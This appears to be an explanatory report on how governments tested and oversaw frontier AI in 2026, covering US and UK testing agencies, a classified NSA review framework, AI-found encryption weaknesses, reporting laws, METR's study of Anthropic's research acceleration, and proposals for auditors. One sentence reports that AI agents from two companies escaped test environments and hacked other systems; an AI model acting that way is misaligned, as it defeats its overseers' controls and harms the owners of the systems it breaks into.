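Like AISI, CAISI limited how many tokens the models could use. It acknowledged that its scores on one software benchmark tended to be lower than other testers', probably in part for this reason. The limit applied to every model, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects their absolute scores. But if stronger models gain more from extra tokens, as AISI found, the true gap may have been wider than the one CAISI measured.

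In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though some still appeared at first. A NIST assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out that summer, and CAISI and AISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the newer reports no longer covered Chinese propaganda, which CAISI was supposed to study under the president's plan. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had already asked the White House to let publication resume. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings helped other researchers and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

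### Executive Order 14409

The instruction to stop publishing came a week after Trump had given the main role in testing to other agencies. He did so in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but postponed the signing at short notice.

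The order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

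*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says the draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, to the officials the agencies must consult. This gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, a say in designing the system, but the order does not list Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult before ruling on a particular model.

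For a participating company's model, the order could reduce both delay and lack of access. Thirty days is enough for serious testing, given that AISI published results for Mythos Preview within ten days of its announcement. But the access period starts shortly before release to partners, and a company may have used the model internally for months by then. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but they don't have to. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being dangerous in biology or able to speed up AI research.

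### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House then declined to publish it, although the document itself is not classified. The tests and the threshold are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that developers of open-source models had largely been left out. A coalition from the left and right called for publication.

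CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed almost nothing. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September.

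There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and DeepSeek's results show how much better a model can score on familiar benchmarks than on private ones. A company that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Detailed results could also help attackers decide which model to steal or which weakness to exploit.

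These reasons do not justify withholding everything. CAISI kept PortBench's tasks private but published what the test measured, how it was scored and how the models performed. The government could likewise describe its procedures without revealing any questions. Secrecy is also hard to defend as a protection against developers, because three of the largest have read a draft that the public and smaller competitors cannot see. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, warned that the arrangement invites corruption and avoidable mistakes.

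The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the mistakes. The NSA helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch an error. The CIA's tests of Iraq's aluminium tubes show the danger, because the agency excluded the Energy Department's specialists from them. If an NSA test stopped a model too early, a dangerous model could look safe, and nobody outside the agency would know to ask about the token budget.

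The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards before the agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the AI developers they would assess. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The extra review would take time, and the government has at most 30 days, but the centres could check the tests before any model arrived. The centres would not be fully independent, because many of them work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

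## The NSA and the encryption findings of 2026

Government assessors of AI have mostly had to catch up with the companies. In cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, intelligence agencies by contrast employed many of the best people for decades and knew things that university researchers did not. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. The NSA had staff who could judge the findings. Whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses is not public.

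### When the agencies were ahead

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British agency GCHQ, argued in a secret paper that they could do without one. The recipient could publish the instructions for encrypting a message and keep secret only what was needed to decrypt it. Ellis could not find a mathematical function that would do this, but Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one in November 1973.

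In Cocks's method, the recipient picks two prime numbers and publishes their product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. With the toy primes 3 and 5, *n* is 15. The message 2 becomes 8, because 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The recipient raises 8 to the power 7, divides by 15 and gets back a remainder of 2. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the exponent 7. The method relied on nobody having a practical way to recover very large primes from their product.

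Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a scheme very like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ was nearly seven years ahead on the idea and about three and a half years ahead on a working method, but it did not reveal this until December 1997. It had made little use of the invention, which became a foundation of internet commerce after outsiders rediscovered it.

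The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977, shows a longer lead. The NSA had advised on the design, and IBM would not explain how it had chosen the tables that scramble the data. Some academics suspected the agency had planted a weakness in them. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and infers the key from how the difference spreads. It worked well against several ciphers, but DES was unusually resistant. Even their improved version needed about 140 trillion chosen messages to break it.

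Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained in 1994 that the team had known of the attack by 1974, had built the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. The journalist Steven Levy later reported that the agency apparently knew the technique too. The academics had suspected sabotage in a part of the cipher that its designers had strengthened. Their complaint about the key was better founded. A Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter one, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

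IBM's researchers found the attack on DES independently, so the lead wasn't purely the government's. But anyone who judged the state of cryptography from published work would have been up to 16 years behind. Secrecy kept outsiders at a distance from the agencies, much as it now keeps officials at a distance from AI companies.

### Private warnings, then a public one

The US government was already replacing its older encryption in 2026 because a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, relies on different mathematics that should withstand attacks by these machines. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the switch.

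VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks about AI and encryption began that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Around the end of September, the NSA announced new post-quantum measures and gave quantum computing as the reason. If VandeHei's dates are right, the agency had been hearing about the AI progress for weeks or months and left it out of its public explanation.

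On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems, which include those holding classified information, to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said that these and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to read once they could, so even a distant threat can endanger messages sent today. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director judged that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

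Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The warning also caused confusion because many readers connected it to research on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's research, concerned algorithms currently in use, and was both "new" and "valid", according to Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

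Two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the government had been referring to these on 2 December. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards adopted by NIST. The companies say they told the government "promptly", but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the government waited to hear.

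VandeHei's report that nobody had cracked encryption does not contradict the joint statement. Cryptographers count an attack as a weakness if it takes less work than the designers intended, even if that is still far more work than anyone could do. DES had such a weakness after 1990, when an attack required 140 trillion chosen messages, fewer than the number of possible keys but more than a real attacker could obtain.

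### Checking the news

The NSA has long described itself as the largest American employer of mathematicians. Tens of thousands of military staff, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to test leading models for dangerous abilities and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The claim is more plausible for cryptography than for testing, where it goes too far because CAISI also tests models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) does report, however, that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme.

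Such staff are especially useful here because a mathematical attack is usually much easier to check than to discover. An expert can follow the argument line by line or test the method on a small key. An agency can therefore verify a company's finding without having a model that could have produced it. Scores on AISI's hacking tests, which vary with the token budget, are harder to interpret.

The agency can check a reported weakness, but it cannot learn from this what the companies' next model will find, or whether a foreign laboratory has found the same weakness. The government's judgement that there was no immediate threat depends partly on such questions, and the government says it reached that judgement "in consultation with these technology companies". The companies had reason to play down the danger, since alarm could lead to restrictions on their research. But they also knew the methods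 best, and the agency's estimate would have been worse without them.

Britain's confirmation adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and referred questions about its origin to the NSA. The NCSC may well have checked the work itself, since it belongs to GCHQ, which has its own mathematicians, but Martin's account does not establish that it did.

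The agencies and the companies also set different timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years' time, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse insisted that it was not optional. The gap could mean that the people closest to the discovery see more urgency, but it could equally mean that two young technology companies have less old equipment to replace than a whole country does. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals, and said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

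Other public bodies offered less. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December. It promised a faster timetable for retiring old standards but did not specify which standards the private findings affected. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained about this in a blog post, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He found it odd that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful official source of technical information. Academic cryptographers mostly stayed silent, and Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy. Companies and public offices that did not know the details had to plan an expensive upgrade based on rumours, and he feared that hurried changes would take down important systems.

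### Whether the NSA already knew

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first, and answered that only people with access to classified information can say. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed the agency's bulk collection and hacking but very little about its code-breaking. GCHQ's history shows that an agency can keep a major mathematical discovery to itself for decades, even after outsiders publish the same result.

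The NSA's behaviour is weak evidence of whether it already knew of the weaknesses. VandeHei writes that the companies' news "spooked" the agency and that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. An agency would probably act this way if it had just learned of the weaknesses, or if it had known for years and now feared that China would learn of them too. A request to stop the research would make sense in both cases. Whitehouse's word "new" does not settle the matter, since he may have meant new to Britain or to the public, and an official protecting an older secret would be unlikely to call it old.

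If the NSA did know, it would have been ahead of the companies on the mathematics and would have learned from their reports mainly that AI could now find such weaknesses. It would also have left American systems exposed so that it could keep reading other people's messages. Soghoian argues that in that case the country could have avoided a rushed and costly migration, and that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics itself.

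If the NSA did not already know of the findings, the state has lost its old lead in at least one part of cryptography. That would not prove that the agency had underestimated AI, because it has published no forecast of AI's code-breaking ability that could be checked against the results. The companies described their progress as faster than expected, so people at the research frontier were apparently surprised too. The government may simply have been surprised some weeks after they were.

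### The request to pause

The administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. He could not establish whether every company had complied. Citing Reuters, Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that all three did, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause but wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to act.

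Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for laying theoretical foundations of cryptography, supported caution about disclosure but opposed slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so research that finds flaws makes later ciphers stronger. She also argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her approvingly have an interest in continuing the research, but neither fact weakens her argument much.

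The findings support her second point, because two companies reached them separately. The older cases are more mixed, because outsiders caught up with Cocks in less than four years, but the attack on DES stayed out of the open literature for 16. AI has probably shortened such intervals. AISI found that open-weight models trailed in hacking by four to seven months. If other developers trail by about as much in mathematics, a pause would gain only months.

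Those months could still be valuable, because thieves cannot steal an attack that nobody has worked out, and Anthropic and OpenAI need until mid-2027 to protect their own systems. But during a pause, defenders would not learn which other algorithms are weak, while any rival who kept working might. A pause therefore makes most sense if it is short and the government already knows enough to tell people what to replace. Restricting access to the findings, which the companies say they have done, addresses part of the theft risk with fewer drawbacks.

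Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that the NSA was considering longer-lasting controls by 6 December. According to Faisal, the proposals include requiring security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limiting what commercial users can do with AI to find flaws in encryption, and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. An agency that both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones would then decide whether to use a weakness or have it fixed, before anyone outside knew there was a choice. But the companies reported the 2026 findings voluntarily, and without a rule like this, the government would depend on them to do so again.

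## Laws that make AI companies report to governments

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about their encryption findings. Several laws now require AI companies to report on some of their work, so that officials depend less on voluntary disclosure. These requirements are weakest for models that companies use internally but don't release. An outside investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 showed how much outsiders can learn from such models about the pace of progress, and how much a company can still withhold.

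### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

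METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

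The unreleased models' scores mattered because they showed whether the faster pace had lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that much less plausible. However, METR relied on Anthropic's records for this evidence. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

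METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered substantially in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the largest of these other factors. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life".

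In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this can be compatible with only a doubling of the rate of progress. Training compute and better algorithms both make models more capable, and their growth rates add up. If algorithms used to supply half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, though Cotra allows for two to three times.

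Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing grows no faster, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour, the square of the speed-up. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current figure for labour is about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The agreement with the staff polls is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

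METR's estimate surprised some close observers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected" and put it five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. The whole group now expects this in 2027. Mowshowitz thought such forecasters should not have been surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier. But outsiders had good reason to be wary of Anthropic's estimates of its own progress, because they could not check the evidence.

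### The August report and the redactions

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. In the public version of its August 2026 report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

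The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company reaches it by observing or expecting progress at that rate, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

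Anthropic made a clearer public statement in filings meant for investors. In early November, it wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. US securities law required the filings in order to protect shareholders, and it does not give AI regulators the evidence behind such statements.

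Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could say when a redaction affected its conclusions but not what was missing. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can see that conclusion but little of the analysis behind it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a finding.

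Anthropic withheld the full text from a parliamentary committee as well as the public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for it in November, and White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that these were reasons not to publish the material but did not rule out sharing it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Britain's AISI also relies on companies' goodwill for its access to models.

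### What the laws require

The first broad American reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. The duty applied before release, so it covered internal models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

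California and New York then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models above the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

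The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how companies can comply. The table compares the four arrangements. Much of it draws on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which examines the laws as they stood in January 2026.

| | Who reports | What and when | Unreleased models | Who can check |
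|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order of 2023** (revoked 2025) | Companies training models above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures and safety test results, on a continuing basis | Covered from the planning stage | The federal government, mainly from the companies' reports |
| **California, SB 53** | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months; safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered, with some key terms undefined | No independent verification, but protection for some whistleblowers |
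| **New York, RAISE Act** (from 2027) | Similar developers, which must also register | Similar summaries; safety incidents within 72 hours | Covered, with the same undefined terms | No independent verification and no whistleblower protection |
| **EU AI Act and code** | Providers of models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; a detailed report at market release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Partly covered, but the detailed report comes only at release | The European Commission, which can test models itself |

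California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use, but they require only a summary of the company's own assessment. Such a summary can be uninformative. In Anthropic's August report, for example, "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the private version, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Some duties also depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither law defines the word.

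The revenue threshold spares small firms, but it also means that a laboratory funded by investors could build a very strong model and, if it sold nothing, never have to send California a quarterly summary. Three months is also a long interval, because at the current pace time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 between summaries.

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the four. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Companies still decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

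The Commission may soon test its powers. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing. Kwon and Casper read the exemption more narrowly, as applying only to systems that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research. On their reading, a model that also writes a company's commercial software would not be exempt.

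### The circular problem

Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator may have legal powers it cannot use. Those powers apply only if a company's system falls under the law, which can depend on what the system can do and how employees use it. Officials can learn this about a commercial product from customers, researchers, journalists and competitors. They lack these sources for a purely internal model, so the regulator needs the company's records to show that it is entitled to demand them.

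The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have let officials request a model's code, training data and parameters, but only if they already knew which company to investigate. The bill would also have imposed no penalty until the company released the model externally.

The argument is weaker against laws that require companies to report to governments. The 2023 order required this, and the EU's notification rule does too. Both base this duty on training compute, which a company knows precisely and outsiders can roughly estimate from its chips and data centres. New York's register will list the large developers for officials, but not the systems they run internally. A company could still choose not to report, so such rules also need inspections or whistleblower protections to make that risky.

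Compute thresholds have another weakness. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so an official who tracked only the size of training runs could have missed the acceleration. Governments can use a threshold to identify which companies should report, but the reports must include measures of capability and of how much research AI is doing.

Regulators of older industries rarely have to guess which documents to request, because companies need permission before they start. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit trial protocols before and during testing.

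### Three bills in Congress

Federal testing arrangements under Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. Three proposals in Congress would change this, although none was law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

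- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

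Approval before release would give officials a strong bargaining position, because a company that withheld evidence could not sell its model. But the requirement would not by itself cover a model that the company kept for its own research. Evaluators inside the companies would help more with the circular problem, since they could notice a system that nobody had reported. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

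Congress could get some of the facts sooner. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full METR report. A subpoena would give them information from one company at one moment, which could help them write a reporting law but would not replace one.

Anthropic also favours legislation. White's letter mentions an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better ones. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to measure how fast that process was happening at a company, which would require much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

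### Leaks, costs and selective reports

Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable. A short description of a training method could save a competitor months of experiments, and an agency that held several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce this risk by asking how fast capabilities are improving but not how the company improved them. METR's experience suggests that this would not tell them enough, because the evidence it found most useful included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

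Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is a better answer. Inspectors could visit the company to read its most sensitive material and take away only their conclusions. They might still leak something, but the company already accepts that risk with its own employees.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, or roughly half a year of one person's time. This leaves out the hours Anthropic's staff spent preparing data and answering questions, but even several times as much would be a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Reporting could be a burden for small developers, which is the main argument for California's revenue threshold despite the gap it leaves.

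Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Anthropic could accurately have reported that its staff said AI made them 12 times faster, that its benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or that scores were rising only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other companies' models. An official who received only one of these figures would form a very different impression depending on which one it was.

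In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR considered poor evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so when the August report appeared. METR examined a section of the August report only because it was already studying the company.

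Whistleblower protection helps when a report is false, but most selective reports contain nothing false. Officials also need to choose some of the measures themselves and see the underlying data. In the August case, Anthropic was franker in the version it did not publish, so companies may well tell a regulator more in confidence than they would tell the public.

The agency that receives the reports must then be able to understand them. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Even METR's specialists and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The expert American analysts who read about the calcium orders from Bitterfeld in 1947 had the right figure but explained it away. An office without experts would be more likely to file the reports unread or accept the company's interpretation.

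### Private auditors

One reply is to have private specialists examine AI companies under state supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep access to a company's models, training processes, records and staff, covering internal systems as well as products. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

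METR's work at Anthropic resembled such an audit, but the company controlled more of it than Brundage and colleagues recommend. Anthropic could decline requests and had the final say on redactions. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Legal rights of access would remove the pressure to avoid criticising redactions, and the proposed waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies would reduce the conflict created by job offers.

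Payment creates a further conflict, since an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a client that can replace it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, and Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want companies to disclose what they pay auditors, and want researchers to explore other ways of funding audits. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR and other organisations that could do this auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they also know from experience what companies refuse to show.

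Audits have technical limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, so the researchers recommend automated monitoring between deeper reviews and want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

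The main attraction for a government is that supervising auditors takes fewer specialists than examining every company, but it still takes some. An official who cannot follow the arguments for METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4 cannot tell a careful auditor from a compliant one, and many of the people who can follow them work for the AI companies.

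## Bringing AI company staff into government

Governments that lack people who can interpret evidence about AI have tried hiring or borrowing staff from AI companies. Former company staff hold several of the top posts at Britain's AISI, and since 2025 the US government has started schemes to bring in technologists from industry. People who keep their company jobs while they serve have the most current knowledge but also the strongest reason to favour the company.

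### What insiders know

Much of what companies learn about their models never appears in a paper or a safety report. An engineer who has trained models may know which methods failed and how much a score usually rises with better tools. This knowledge helps most when a model does badly in a test, because somebody has to decide whether the model or the test is at fault. AISI's staff, for example, recognised that their own token limit had lowered the scores, which an office without such people might have accepted. Former employees also know which team at a company can answer a question.

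According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But AISI also has a large budget and early access to models, so no one can tell from its record how much its staff's backgrounds contributed. Even with these staff, AISI has twice underestimated how fast AI hacking abilities would improve. In the LEAP forecasting panel, industry experts' predictions barely differed from other experts'. Company experience therefore probably helps more with testing today's models than with predicting the next ones.

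Knowledge of particular models also goes out of date quickly. At the current pace, an engineer who left a company a year ago worked with models that had about a tenth of today's time horizon, and one who left two years ago worked with models that had about a hundredth. Testing skills and contacts stay useful longer, though former colleagues may not be free to discuss unreleased work.

### Routes into government

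The table compares three routes that the US government already uses.

| Route | Who pays | How long | Main conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment, through the Defense Department's exchange | The company | 3 months to 2 years, renewable up to 4 | Federal ethics law, no access to commercially valuable secrets, no "inherently governmental" work |
| Fixed-term hiring, through the US Tech Force | The agency, while company shares may keep vesting | 1 to 2 years | Recusal (taking no part) in matters affecting the employer |
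| Part-time commission, in the Army's Detachment 201 | The company for the regular job, the Army for reserve duty | One weekend a month and two weeks a year | Recusal, financial disclosure, legal review of each task |

The law behind the Defense Department's staff exchange, reproduced by FindLaw, forbids companies to recover a secondee's pay through federal contracts. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) adds that participants must disclose their finances and take ethics training. The law would make it hard to use secondees to assess AI, because it bars them from seeing non-public information that is commercially valuable to their employer. Under that rule, an OpenAI engineer would probably be unable to test an unreleased Anthropic model. Secondees are also barred from "inherently governmental" work, which is reserved for officials, so they probably could not rule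 that a model was too dangerous to release.

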